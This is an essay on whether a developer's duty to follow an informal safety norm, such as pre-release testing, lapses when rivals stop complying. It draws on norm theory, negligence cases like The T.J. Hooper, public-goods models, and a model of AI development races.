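# Whether the duty to follow an informal safety norm depends on others following it

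## What an informal safety norm is, and how a duty can depend on other people

An informal safety norm is a rule about avoiding danger that a group treats as binding although no law enforces it. For example, climbing partners check each other's knots before they leave the ground, and some manufacturers test their products for hazards far more than the law requires. Philosophers disagree about whether a member of the group still has a duty to follow such a rule if the others stop following it or never started, largely because they disagree about where the duty comes from.

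Suppose that five developers, A, B, C, D and E, are each about to release a product that could injure its users. A developer can find most of the serious dangers by testing for a few months before release. No law requires the tests, and none of the five has signed an agreement to run them. But all five have always tested, each knows that the others do, and people in the trade say that one does not release an untested product. Then D and E openly stop testing, which lets them release early and save the cost of the tests. Are A, B and C still bound to test? One can also ask whether A would be bound to test first in a trade where nobody ever had.

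### Social norms, conventions and moral rules

The word "norm" covers several kinds of rule, and people respond differently to each when others stop following it. Many of the terms for telling them apart come from Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies norms with game theory and experiments. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), starts with the problem people face before they have any rule.

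Sometimes people face only a coordination problem, in which everyone wants to do whatever the rest do and several arrangements would work. A convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves it. Under the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition, almost everyone conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and wants any further person to conform provided that the rest do. There must also be an alternative that people would have been just as ready to follow if the rest had followed it instead. Driving on one side of the road is the standard example. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left while expecting everyone else to drive on the right (Bicchieri 2017, *Diagnosing Norms*).

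Pre-release testing is a different problem, since a developer who fully expects the others to test can still gain by skipping. Suppose A and B are the only developers, with the payoffs from Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma. If both test, each gets 3. If both skip, accidents drive customers away from the whole industry and each gets 1. If only one skips, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A therefore earns more by skipping whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B tests, 1 rather than 0 if B skips), and the same holds for B. Two developers who care only about earnings end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

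For Bicchieri, a social norm is an informal rule for situations like this one, where interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. People who follow the norm stop ranking the outcomes by earnings alone. A developer who follows the testing norm most prefers that both test, then that both skip, then that it skips while the other tests, and last that it tests alone. It therefore prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. Parts of the testing norm may still be conventional, such as which of two equally good test procedures everybody uses.

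In this vocabulary, a moral rule is one that a person intends to follow whatever others do. For Bicchieri, the difference between a moral rule and a social norm lies in people's attitudes, so the same rule can be a moral rule for one person and a social norm for another. A might test because it thinks it wrong to sell a dangerous product, B because it expects the others to test and knows that they expect B to test too, and C only because faulty products are bad for business. A review of Bicchieri's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an everyday example, in which some people wash their hands to protect their own health and others to help protect everyone's. A, B and C behave the same way while everyone tests, and the difference between them shows only when D and E stop testing.

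This use of "moral" describes how people hold a rule and leaves open whether they are right to. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, distinguish a rule that some group accepts from a principle that is valid whether or not anyone accepts it. Whether A, B and C are bound is a question about valid principles, so a survey of people in the trade could not settle it alone.

### The conditions for a social norm

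Bicchieri's full definition concerns a rule R, a type of situation S with mixed motives, and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P is made up of people who meet these conditions:

1. Contingency: the person knows of R and knows that it covers situations of type S.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to conform to R in such situations, on condition that both of these expectations are in place:
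   - (a) Empirical expectations: the person believes that enough of P conforms to R.
   - (b) Normative expectations: the person believes that enough of P expects him or her to conform. For some people this will not do, and they need (b′), normative expectations with sanctions: the belief that these others also want the person to conform and may reward or punish.

All five developers know the rule, but contingency also requires them to agree on what counts as a release. D could call its product a "trial version" and claim that the rule does not apply to it. Bicchieri's example of such avoidance is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. Rather than break their norms of reciprocity, the Ik avoided situations in which those norms applied. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay, and they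 hunted alone so that they would meet nobody with a claim to share the catch.

D and E weakened the others' empirical expectations when they stopped testing. Each developer used to see all four of the others testing, and A, B and C now see two out of four. Bicchieri allows each person a different threshold, so there is no general answer to whether two is enough. If A needs half of the others to test and B needs three quarters, A's condition still holds and B's has failed. These conditions depend on what each developer believes the others are doing, so B would have gone on testing if D and E had stopped in secret.

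When a developer would gain by skipping the tests, believing that others will run them is not enough to make it run them too. A must also have a normative expectation, the belief that the others think A ought to test. A may find their view reasonable and want to act on it, while C might ignore it if the trade press did not name developers who skip. If D and E skip the tests but still say that everyone ought to run them, they weaken A's empirical expectation that others will test but can leave the normative one intact. If they also announce that the tests were always a waste of time, they weaken both.

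### Acceptance and compliance

By this definition, a social norm can exist while nobody follows it, because it exists if enough people have the conditional preference. People follow it only if enough of them also believe that the conditions are met. For example, all five developers could be releasing untested products even though each would test once it could count on the others to do so. A convention, by contrast, exists only if people follow it. If nobody drives on the right, driving on the right is only a possible convention.

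Southwood and Eriksson also hold that norms can exist without matching behaviour, but they think Bicchieri identifies the wrong mental state. Wanting to do something if others do it is different from judging that one must. In their example, a woman who keeps it secret that she is a lesbian would very much like to be open about it if other lesbians were, but she need not think that she or anybody else is required to be. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, they argue that to accept a rule is to treat it as a standard, which means criticising those who break it, demanding that they keep it, and admitting that such criticism is fair when directed at oneself. Chess players have that attitude to the rule for moving the queen.

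Their notion is more useful for a question about duty, because B's willingness to test if the others do may be only commercial prudence. Acceptance therefore means believing that the rule ought to be followed, and compliance means doing what the rule requires. A person can do either without the other.

Compliance can fall while acceptance does not, and the reverse can also happen. D and E might run out of money, skip the tests, hide the fact, and agree when challenged that they have done wrong. Lawless's *Social Norms and Social Practices* notes that some theorists allow for a norm that many people secretly break, where general disapproval explains why they hide it. In the opposite case, all five test, but each privately thinks the tests worthless and supposes that the other four would be outraged if it stopped. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. On Bicchieri's definition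 a norm still exists here, because believing that others approve is sufficient. Lawless counts this as a strength of the definition, while Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, including Southwood and Eriksson, count it as a weakness. Their own definition requires that a significant proportion of the group actually hold the attitudes and that a significant proportion know this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reproduces that definition in its revised text.

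So "the others have stopped following the norm" may mean either that D and E no longer test or that they no longer think anyone should. The difference matters if norms bind because people accept them.

### Preferring to comply and being obliged to comply

The same Stanford entry describes a large band of thieves moving into a community with strict norms of honesty. In time, people stop expecting honesty from one another and "would find no reason to be honest themselves". This is believable as a prediction of how the townspeople would behave. It is easily mistaken for a claim about what they owe each other, which would need an argument that the entry does not give or set out to give.

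The claim that people prefer to follow a norm only if others do is psychological. It neither entails nor follows from the moral claim that people are obliged to follow the norm only if others do. An obligation that holds only if a stated condition is met is called a conditional obligation.

A person may want to follow a norm only if others do, yet have a duty to follow it regardless. Bicchieri concedes in a footnote that even the commitment not to kill may give way. Someone living among people who murder daily and think nothing of it would probably resist at first, then retaliate, and finally join in, feeling complacent rather than remorseful. She points to the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. If she is right, very few human commitments are in fact unconditional, but it does not follow that the killings became permissible once enough people took part. Similarly,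 B may find that it no longer wants to test, but that does not settle whether it may stop.

The reverse is also possible. A might be cautious by temperament and test even if no other developer did, yet owe the effort to the other developers only as long as they make it too. If they stopped and A kept testing, it would be doing more for them than it had to.

On Bicchieri's reading, David Hume held that we are obliged to follow the rules of justice on condition that we can expect others to follow them. Bicchieri concludes that these rules are social norms, because people's preference for following them is conditional, and adds that how people justify their allegiance makes no difference to the classification. This is a sensible way to classify rules, but it means that the classification can't support Hume's claim about obligation, which needs its own argument. The test in *Diagnosing Norms*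 has the same limit. If I defend taking more than my share by saying that others are unfair too, I show that my preference for fairness was conditional all along, but not whether my excuse is a good one.

### Four ways in which a duty can depend on others

Even the moral claim can mean several things, because other people's conduct can affect what a duty requires, how much weight it has, how hard it is to fulfil, how much blame a breach deserves, or whether the duty exists at all.

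Driving shows most clearly how other people can affect the content of a duty. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, describes a view on which the norm of driving on the right only causes people to drive on the right, and a separate principle against causing needless harm then requires each driver to do the same. The duty not to endanger people exists whatever other drivers do, and their behavior only determines what it requires. This kind of dependence need not make a duty less demanding. If the five developers used to share lists of the dangers they had found, and D and E no longer contribute, A may have to search more widely than before.

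Whether other considerations outweigh a duty depends on its weight and on how burdensome it is to follow. Philosophers call a duty pro tanto if it has real weight but something else can outweigh it. As Testini summarises the political philosopher Laura Valentini's theory, people have a pro tanto duty to follow certain norms out of respect for others' commitment to them. The strength of the duty varies with the strength of that commitment, and there is no such duty where following the norm would be too burdensome. D and E could therefore weaken A's duty by ceasing to care about the norm. They could also make testing more burdensome for A, without weakening the reasons for it, by reaching A's customers months before A does. Even if that burden outweighs A's duty to test, A might still owe its customers a plain warning that it has not run the tests.

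Other people's conduct can change how much someone is blamed for breaking a duty without changing the duty itself. Bicchieri imagines a man who has been lied to so often that he no longer expects the truth from anyone. If he were told that people expect the truth from him, he would probably find the expectation illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying. This is again a prediction about feelings, but a similar point applies to moral judgments. If B stops testing after losing half its customers to D and E, people may reasonably blame B less than D. B might still have wronged a user its product injures, because an excuse for breaking a duty presupposes that the duty existed.

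The existence of a duty can also depend on other people. Testini observes that murder is wrong whatever a community believes about it. The duty not to murder is practice-independent, meaning it would hold even if no one followed or accepted a rule against murder. A duty not to jump the queue for a bus is practice-dependent, because it exists only where people accept or follow a rule of queuing. If everyone at a stop heads straight for the door, a newcomer who does the same takes nobody's place in line.

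The terms come from Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), which applies them to judgements rather than duties. A judgement is practice-dependent if the person making it would have to cite a social practice as part of its justification. W.A. Edmundson, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2012, points out that a judgement still counts as practice-independent if the practice only triggers the conditions under which a moral principle applies. The same reasoning can be applied to the driver's duty. Which side to drive on varies from country to country, but the underlying duty does not come from the traffic convention.

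A simple way to sort such cases comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began asking children about different kinds of wrongdoing in the 1970s. In the method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, children heard that a child had pushed another off a swing, or chewed gum in class, and were asked whether this would still be wrong at a school that had no rule against it. They typically said yes for unprovoked harm and no for chewing gum, and most could draw the distinction by their fourth birthday. The test shows how people classify a wrong but not that their judgement is true, and the entry criticizes researchers in this tradition for sometimes writing as if it showed both.

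Turiel's question, applied to the developers, is whether it would be wrong to release an untested and possibly dangerous product in a trade where nobody had ever tested. Someone who answers yes thinks at least part of the duty is practice-independent, but the rest may depend on the practice. One could think that every developer must look for serious dangers whatever others do, but that the duty to use the trade's own laboratory, or to wait the customary number of months, ends when the custom does.

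How much of the duty to test remains after D and E stop following the norm depends on what grounds the duty. The ground might be the harm an untested product could do to its users, or the good that testing does, which may depend on how much difference one developer makes. It might also be what would happen if everyone skipped the tests, or fairness to those who still bear the burden of running them. Some philosophers think that a group's acceptance of a norm can itself bind its members. A developer may also have bound itself, by a promise or by a public commitment to test as long as its competitors do.

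## The duty not to expose people to avoidable danger

If developers have to test because untested products injure people, it seems to matter little whether other developers test as well. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer that releases an untested product exposes people to a risk of serious injury, and it could have found the danger at a reasonable cost.
2. Each of those people has a claim against that developer not to expose them to such a risk.
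3. If one developer ignores claims of this kind, the others still have to respect the claims against them.
4. So each developer has a duty to test before it releases anything, even if nobody else does.

This duty is unconditional only in the sense that it applies whether or not others comply. It is still pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and the word "reasonable" makes the burden of complying relevant. A developer can satisfy the duty without its rivals' help by releasing nothing.

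### Claims against each developer

The third premise relies on a familiar feature of duties not to harm, which is that each individual has them separately. *Partial Compliance Theory* (Kugelberg and Stemplowska), a survey of what morality requires when people fall short of it, describes the duty not to harm this way. Beneficence may be different, because people can share the task of helping. But with a constraint against killing, Murphy (2000) writes in *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, "we are not in it together, but each on our own". If D sells a heater that burns a customer, the customer has a complaint against D. It is hard to see how this could give A permission to burn somebody else.

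The second premise is less secure. Suppose A skips the tests and its product happens to be safe. Nobody gets hurt, so it is unclear who could complain. One answer uses Derek Parfit's distinction between what someone ought to do given all the facts and what they ought to do given their evidence. Kugelberg and Stemplowska apply this distinction to officials who imprison an innocent person by mistake. A had no evidence that its product was safe, so its users can object to the risk it took with their safety, even though nobody was hurt. But people can't have a claim against every risk, because then nobody could sell even a ladder. The claim has to be against risks that reasonable care would remove, so the second premise depends on what "reasonable cost" means in the first.

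If A's users bought from D instead, they would usually not face the same danger. A's product has its own faults, which only tests of A's product would find, and D's may have worse faults or milder ones. (How much good A's testing does depends partly on how many users would move to D and how many injuries would follow.) Even if the danger were the same, that would not excuse A. Suppose that A and D both buy the same faulty battery from the same supplier, so that a user burned by A's product would otherwise have suffered the same burn from D's. If that excused A, it would equally excuse D, which could point to A, and the user could hold nobody responsible for the burn.

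Some philosophers define harming people as making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and on that definition A does not harm this user. Anyone who accepts the definition has to say either that A did nothing wrong or that A acted wrongly for some other reason, such as disregarding the user's claim. The second option seems much more plausible, but it means that the argument rests on people's claims and that "harm" only loosely describes what A does.

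A could also tell its users plainly that it has not tested the product. A user who understands this, and who could have bought a tested product from B or C, has arguably given up the claim. But the warning doesn't help bystanders, and it helps users less when B and C also stop testing, because people who need the product must then accept the danger or go without. In this respect, the others' failure to test makes A's duty harder to fulfill.

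### What counts as a reasonable cost

In the 1940s the American judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care requires taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose each developer releases one product a year, and each product has a 1 in 50 chance of a fault that would cause $500 million in injuries. If the tests are sure to find the fault, they prevent an expected $10 million in injuries per product.

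Suppose also that the five share a laboratory that costs $15 million a year to run, or $3 million each. When D and E leave, A's share rises to $5 million, and A should still test. If B and C also left, A would have to pay the whole $15 million, which is more than the tests are worth by this formula. A would then not have to keep the laboratory open, but would still have to run any cheaper test that was worth its price. So the others' conduct can change what even this duty requires by changing how much A must pay to take care.

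Profit lost to rivals is a different kind of cost. Suppose A loses $8 million in profit to D and E while it is testing. With its $5 million share of the laboratory, its total cost is $13 million, and A could skip the tests if the lost profit counted as part of the burden. But D and E gain most of the profit A loses, whereas the laboratory's budget pays for staff and equipment that nobody can then use for something else. A lone tester also loses the most business, so counting the lost profit would make the duty weakest in a trade where almost nobody tests and users are in the greatest danger.

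Falling behind can do other real harm. Delay can hurt users who need the product, though less if D and E already sell something similar, even untested. Bankruptcy can destroy jobs and skills as well as move profit from one firm to another. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that deontologists, who think that right and wrong depend on more than outcomes, usually let people refuse to make very large sacrifices to prevent harm to someone else. That permission is much less convincing when the person who wants it would cause the harm. For example, a restaurant that can't afford a refrigerator has to stop serving meat or close.

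Hand's formula is also hard to reconcile with the second premise. It adds up monetary costs across everyone affected, so a large enough cost to the developer could always outweigh one user's injury. Someone who takes individual claims seriously will want a stricter test, at least for grave dangers, and will be even less willing to count A's lost sales.

### "Everyone's doing it"

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that other people's misconduct can release someone from a duty. On his view, a person need not act on the laws of nature when nobody else does and when obeying them would bring about "his own certain ruin". Someone who keeps the rules alone becomes prey to those who break them. This argument has some force between rivals. If D stops sharing its lists of known dangers, A may fairly stop sharing its own lists with D. But if A skips the tests because D did, it exposes its customers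 to danger, and they have broken no rule.

Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, cites Hobbes as a forerunner and asks when the familiar defence works in business. Green wants a justification, which leaves the person with no blame to answer for, rather than an excuse for something impermissible. The paper proposes five prima facie conditions for joining in a common but undesirable practice. In substance they are:

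1. Refusing to join in would do unavoidable harm to oneself.
2. Joining in would not injure others too gravely. Green compares this with a limit on using physical violence when no life is at stake.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave badly.
4. Refusing would not discourage others from behaving badly.
5. Refusing would bring serious and unavoidable harm on other people.

Green sets a demanding standard for "unavoidable" harm, which requires weighing the alternatives impartially. The harm counts as unavoidable if every way of escaping the hardship of refusal would lead to something worse, such as going out of business. A would therefore have to show that it could not survive by running faster tests, releasing fewer products, or persuading customers to pay more for a tested one. Even if A could show this, it would still fail the second condition, because the dangers that pre-release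 testing is meant to find are serious. It may also fail the third if C is wavering and would take A's decision as permission. Skipping tests in secret would not help A, because Green also asks what would follow if people publicly accepted the conduct as allowed.

The fifth condition is the one a careful developer is most likely to invoke. A might say that if it falls behind, D and E will take over the trade and more people will get hurt. Green calls this the Judenrat condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe whose leaders often argued that cooperating in German crimes would prevent even worse suffering. Green thinks their argument was logically valid, but that events usually proved its factual claims tragically wrong. A's prediction concerns a far smaller matter but has the same weakness. A has a strong interest in believing that its survival is good for the public, and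 it may not find out for years whether it was right.

The defence can still succeed under Green's conditions. If everyone in the trade quotes battery life under ideal conditions, and customers have learned to discount the figure, a developer that quoted a realistic number might lose sales without making anybody safer or better informed. It could probably follow the others. Kurt Baier, whom Green also discusses, made the related argument that holding back alone achieves nothing if its only point is to prevent bad consequences that will happen anyway. This is a good argument about a lawn that a hundred other people are going to trample. It does not apply as easily to the tests, because a fault that A finds in its own product will not injure A's users, whatever D does.

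De George (1991), replying to Green's paper the same year in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, observes that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a defence for an act that is otherwise immoral. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it for bribery. Abraham, pleading for Sodom, asked God to spare the city if it held ten just men, and did not suggest that anyone was just for doing what the rest were doing. These are good examples against appealing to numbers alone. Green can agree with them, because none of the five conditions is met merely because many people behave in a certain way; they depend on how others' behaviour changes the burdens and effects of one's own.

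A broader defence is that competition has its own ethics. The philosopher Joseph Heath, who wrote the article *But Everyone Else is Doing It*, compares the ethics of the market to that of sport. He argues that competitors may treat one another in ways that would be unkind elsewhere, such as trying to take all of a rival's customers, because competition within suitable rules tends to benefit people in general. Heath holds that everyday morality governs "administered" transactions, such as those between a manager and staff. Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that Heath fails to show that markets have a separate morality, and that ordinary moral norms already allow competitive behaviour.

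The dispute has limited bearing on testing. Both views allow A to win customers from D with a better or cheaper product, but neither seems to allow A to do so by cutting a safety test that the customers know nothing about. Heath permits hard competition because of the good it does, and it does much less good when sellers can profit from dangers that buyers cannot see.

### The T.J. Hooper

American law students usually study a case about two tugboats to learn what a trade's habits prove about reasonable care. On 7 March 1928 the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on the way to New York, in fair weather. By noon the next day they were off New Jersey in a gale. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank on 10 March after the crew got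 off. The owners of the coal sued the barge owner, the barge owner sued the tugs, and the tugs' owner denied fault.

A government station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts every morning and evening. On 8 March the morning forecast was for increasing easterly winds the next day, and the evening forecast was for them to become "fresh to strong". Neither predicted a gale of fifty miles an hour. But four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had left Virginia the same afternoon, and all four sheltered behind the breakwater on 8 March. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), heard from three of their masters and concluded that none of the three would have stopped without the radio reports. The fourth master did not testify, and Coxe did not decide why that tug had stopped. The masters of the Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, which they owned themselves, but one was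 home-made and neither worked properly. The master of the Montrose said that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the reports. The master of the Hooper first said that he "quite likely" would have, but later qualified his answer.

One captain testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe found that their use was almost universal. On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, found no general custom among tug companies of supplying them. Only one line did so, and the others relied, at most, on their crews. The two findings are compatible if Coxe was counting radios on board, many of which belonged to the masters, while Hand was counting owners who provided them. The difference meant that Coxe could say the tug owner had fallen short of common practice, while Hand had to decide whether an owner must take a precaution that most owners did not take.

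Hand decided that the tug owner had a duty to provide a radio even if other owners did not. A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned of dangers that a tug's crew could learn about in no other way. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and a trade cannot set its own standard. Courts ultimately decide what is required, and some precautions are so imperative that an owner has no excuse for omitting them even if everyone else does. The tug owner had to pay half the barge owner's loss. It also shared liability for the coal with the barge owner, whose barges had been unfit for the voyage.

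Hand's remark about what everybody omits went further than the case required. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and Hand said that in such a case a court could at least conclude that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". This fits the situation in which A, B and C still test and D and E have stopped. Hand's opinion also offers a principle, supported by some earlier cases, for a trade in which nobody has ever tested, but the tugs were not an example of such a trade. Accounts of the case sometimes obscure this distinction. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) says the industry's custom was not to carry radios, but Hand wrote that there was no custom at all.

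The case also helps show whether the duty is to run this particular test or only to take adequate care. The tug owner needed a radio only to get forecasts, but at sea in 1928 there was no other way to get them, so the duty of care amounted to a duty to carry a working radio. If the trade's usual months of testing are only one of several good ways to find serious dangers, D can use another method and wrong nobody, even if its rivals complain that it has broken the norm. The danger to users gives D a reason to use some adequate method, but not to use the same laboratory or test for the same number of months as everyone else. D, however, stopped testing to save time and money.

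### What a custom still proves

Negligence law decides who must pay for an injury, so a court's ruling cannot establish the moral premise by itself. But Hand's reason also applies outside the law. Members of a trade bear the cost of a precaution, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so what they usually do may not be enough.

Custom remains useful as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu reviewed reported American cases about technology and found that defendants almost never win just because they followed a standard, and rarely lose just because they departed from one. They describe custom as "a floor of knowledge" because it can show that a precaution was feasible and that people in the trade knew of the danger. After years of testing, D can hardly claim that tests are impractical or that it had never heard of the faults they find. The same thinking appears in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English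 case of 1837 about a man whose hayrick caught fire by itself and burned nearby buildings. He was liable even though he sincerely believed that the neighbours who had repeatedly warned him were wrong.

A trade with no history of testing differs because a developer there may not know that a test could find the danger, or what it would cost. The first premise of the argument is then harder to establish. What other developers do is evidence for the duty but does not create it. Once one developer has shown that a cheap test works, the rest can no longer plead ignorance, even if none of them follows its example. Similarly, the one tug line that supplied radios made it harder for the others to argue that nobody could be expected to supply them.

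Following a custom can also be evidence of care, but the strength of that evidence depends on the experience behind the custom. Hurwitz and Lu therefore argue that courts should give little weight to customs in AI development. A long-standing engineering practice may reflect decades of accidents, while AI standards have appeared before much of that experience exists. A developer that follows them has shown some prudence but should not expect immunity. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, the court let Tesla cite an industry classification under which its driver-assistance system needed constant human supervision. In 2025 the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

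Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. Courts usually judge doctors by what competent members of the profession do, as other doctors describe it in testimony. Hurwitz and Lu point out that courts mostly defer this way to professions that license and discipline their own members, which software engineering does not. According to Jotwell's review of an article by the legal scholar Bryan Choi, AI development lacks norms of responsible release, so if courts extended the same deference to AI developers, they could do the little that custom requires and escape liability for the harm that follows.

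*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) recommends strict liability for now. It recommends moving later to ordinary reasonable care where experts come to agree on baseline standards, and to the professional standard where they do not and the work calls for judgement. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the injuries its product causes even if it tested carefully, and it cannot excuse a failure to test by pointing out that its competitors did not test either.

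## How much difference one organisation's compliance makes

Someone who doubts that every user has a claim against every developer can still think that developers should test, because tests prevent injuries. On this view, the strength of A's reason to test depends on how much good its tests do, and D and E may have changed that.

How much difference one organisation's compliance makes depends largely on how the efforts of several parties combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the defence of a city. Safety depends on the builders' total effort if the wall's strength comes from all their work added together, on the smallest effort if the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest part, and on the largest effort if there are several walls and only the highest one matters.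 Philosophers often discuss a fourth possibility, the threshold, where contributions achieve nothing until there are enough of them and any further ones are superfluous, as with votes in a referendum.

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts of n parties and X the safety that results. The four rules are:

- Additive: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Threshold: X = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and otherwise X = 0
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
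- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Many real dangers fall between the additive and weakest-link cases. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) covers some of them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. The result is additive if every weight is 1, and a weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.

### Four dangers for the five developers

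Ordinary accidents are close to additive. Suppose that an untested product has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, that a tested one has a 0.5% chance, and that accidents with different products are independent. If k of the five developers test, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.995^k × 0.98^(5−k)

The first power is the chance that no tested product causes an accident, and the second is the chance that no untested one does. The first developer to test cuts the risk from 9.6% to 8.2%, and the last cuts it from 3.9% to 2.5%. So A's tests do almost as much good when nobody else tests as when everybody else does. They do slightly less when nobody else tests because the formula gives the chance of at least one accident, and another developer is then more likely to cause one anyway. The expected number of accidents falls by exactly 0.015 each time a developer starts testing.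 If D and E stop testing, the risk is 5.4%, and it would be 6.8% if A stopped too.

Deliberate misuse can be very different, because a criminal may be able to choose an untested product. Suppose a criminal who wants to hurt people with one of the five products has a 2% chance of succeeding with an untested product and a 0.5% chance with a tested one. If the criminal can tell which products are untested, the risk stays at 2% until all five developers test, and then falls to 0.5%. Once D and E have stopped testing, A's tests do not reduce this risk.

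That result depends on how much the criminal knows. If the criminal picked a product at random, each test would cut the risk by 0.3 points whatever the other developers did. If the criminal found the least guarded product half the time and otherwise picked at random, A's test would cut the risk by 0.15 points even if D and E were unguarded.

The best-shot rule applies if all five products contain the same component and any developer that finds a fault in it tells the rest. One test is then enough, so A's test adds nothing if B and C are testing. If B and C stop as well, A's test is worth the full 1.5 points. Under this rule, A has a stronger reason to test when other developers don't comply.

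As an example of a threshold, suppose a laboratory needs at least three customers to stay open. When all five developers used it, any one of them could have left without closing it. Now that D and E have left, the laboratory needs all three of A, B and C. If B leaves too, A can't keep it open by staying.

The table shows how many percentage points of risk A removes by complying in each case, assuming the laboratory's work is also worth 1.5 points.

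| How efforts combine | No other developer complies | Two others comply | All four others comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Threshold of three | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Best shot | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A single product can carry several of these dangers. A's tests may be useless against the criminal but still find a fault that would have burned A's customers, so A can't justify ending the tests by pointing only to the criminal.

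The table holds the other developers' behaviour fixed, but they may react to what A does. In Varian's model, if only the total effort matters, self-interested parties leave all the work to whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. With a weakest link, each party matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would choose alone, so they can settle at any common level from zero up to a maximum. If they move in turn and can see earlier moves, they settle at the maximum. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding with a weakest link and the most with a best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A's tests might therefore do some good against the criminal after all, if D and E can see them and would rather match them than leave the gap open.

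### When users move to a more dangerous rival

The accident calculation also assumes that A keeps its users. A might object that testing delays its product and sends those users to rivals whose products are even worse.

Suppose that risk is proportional to use, and that the rivals' products carry a 4% risk, twice that of A's product if it were untested. If a share s of A's use moves to them because A tests, the risk to the people who would have used A's product, in per cent, is

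0.5(1 − s) + 4s

Testing backfires only if this exceeds 2, which happens when s is above about 43%. More generally, if t is the risk from A's tested product, u the risk from its untested product and r the risk from the rivals' products, testing backfires when s exceeds (u − t)/(r − t), provided r is greater than t. The limit is 60% if the rivals' risk is 3%, and 16% if it is 10%. If the rivals' products are only as dangerous as A's untested product, the limit is 100%, so testing can't make things worse however many users leave.

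Only lasting moves to dangerous rivals count fully towards s. Users who switch to B or C, or who wait, do not count. If people use a product for two years, and every user went to D during three months of testing and then came back, s would be one eighth. The objection is stronger when a developer releases nothing. The users it turns away face either a 4% risk or none, and the total risk rises if more than half of them go to the dangerous rivals.

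The calculation leaves out what A could have done with the customers and money it loses. A smaller developer may have less to spend on research into better tests, and regulators and other developers may pay less attention to it when they set standards. Anthropic has defended its work on the most advanced AI systems partly on similar grounds.

Such effects can also favour restraint. If A tests and stays in business, customers may start asking D for test results. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country should not try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, an AI system with roughly the full range of human abilities, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If A counts the influence it would lose by testing, it should also count the influence it would have on others by skipping the tests. For one product in the accident example, skipping them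 would have to prevent, on balance, more than 0.015 expected accidents elsewhere, and A should be able to say roughly how.

### Races to be first

Falling behind matters most when the winner gains far more than anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

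Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams take full precautions.

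With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a race between two teams and 0.2 in a race between five, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance for five teams to 60%. With enmity at 1, if two teams know each other's capabilities, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

In the model, one team's extra care reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose one of the five teams doubles its safety to 0.4 while the others stay at 0.2. Its chance of winning drops from 20% to under 7%, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 79%. If all five doubled their safety, the chance of disaster would fall to 60%. The small effect of one team's care depends on the assumptions that only the winner's system can cause a disaster and that the other teams don't react.

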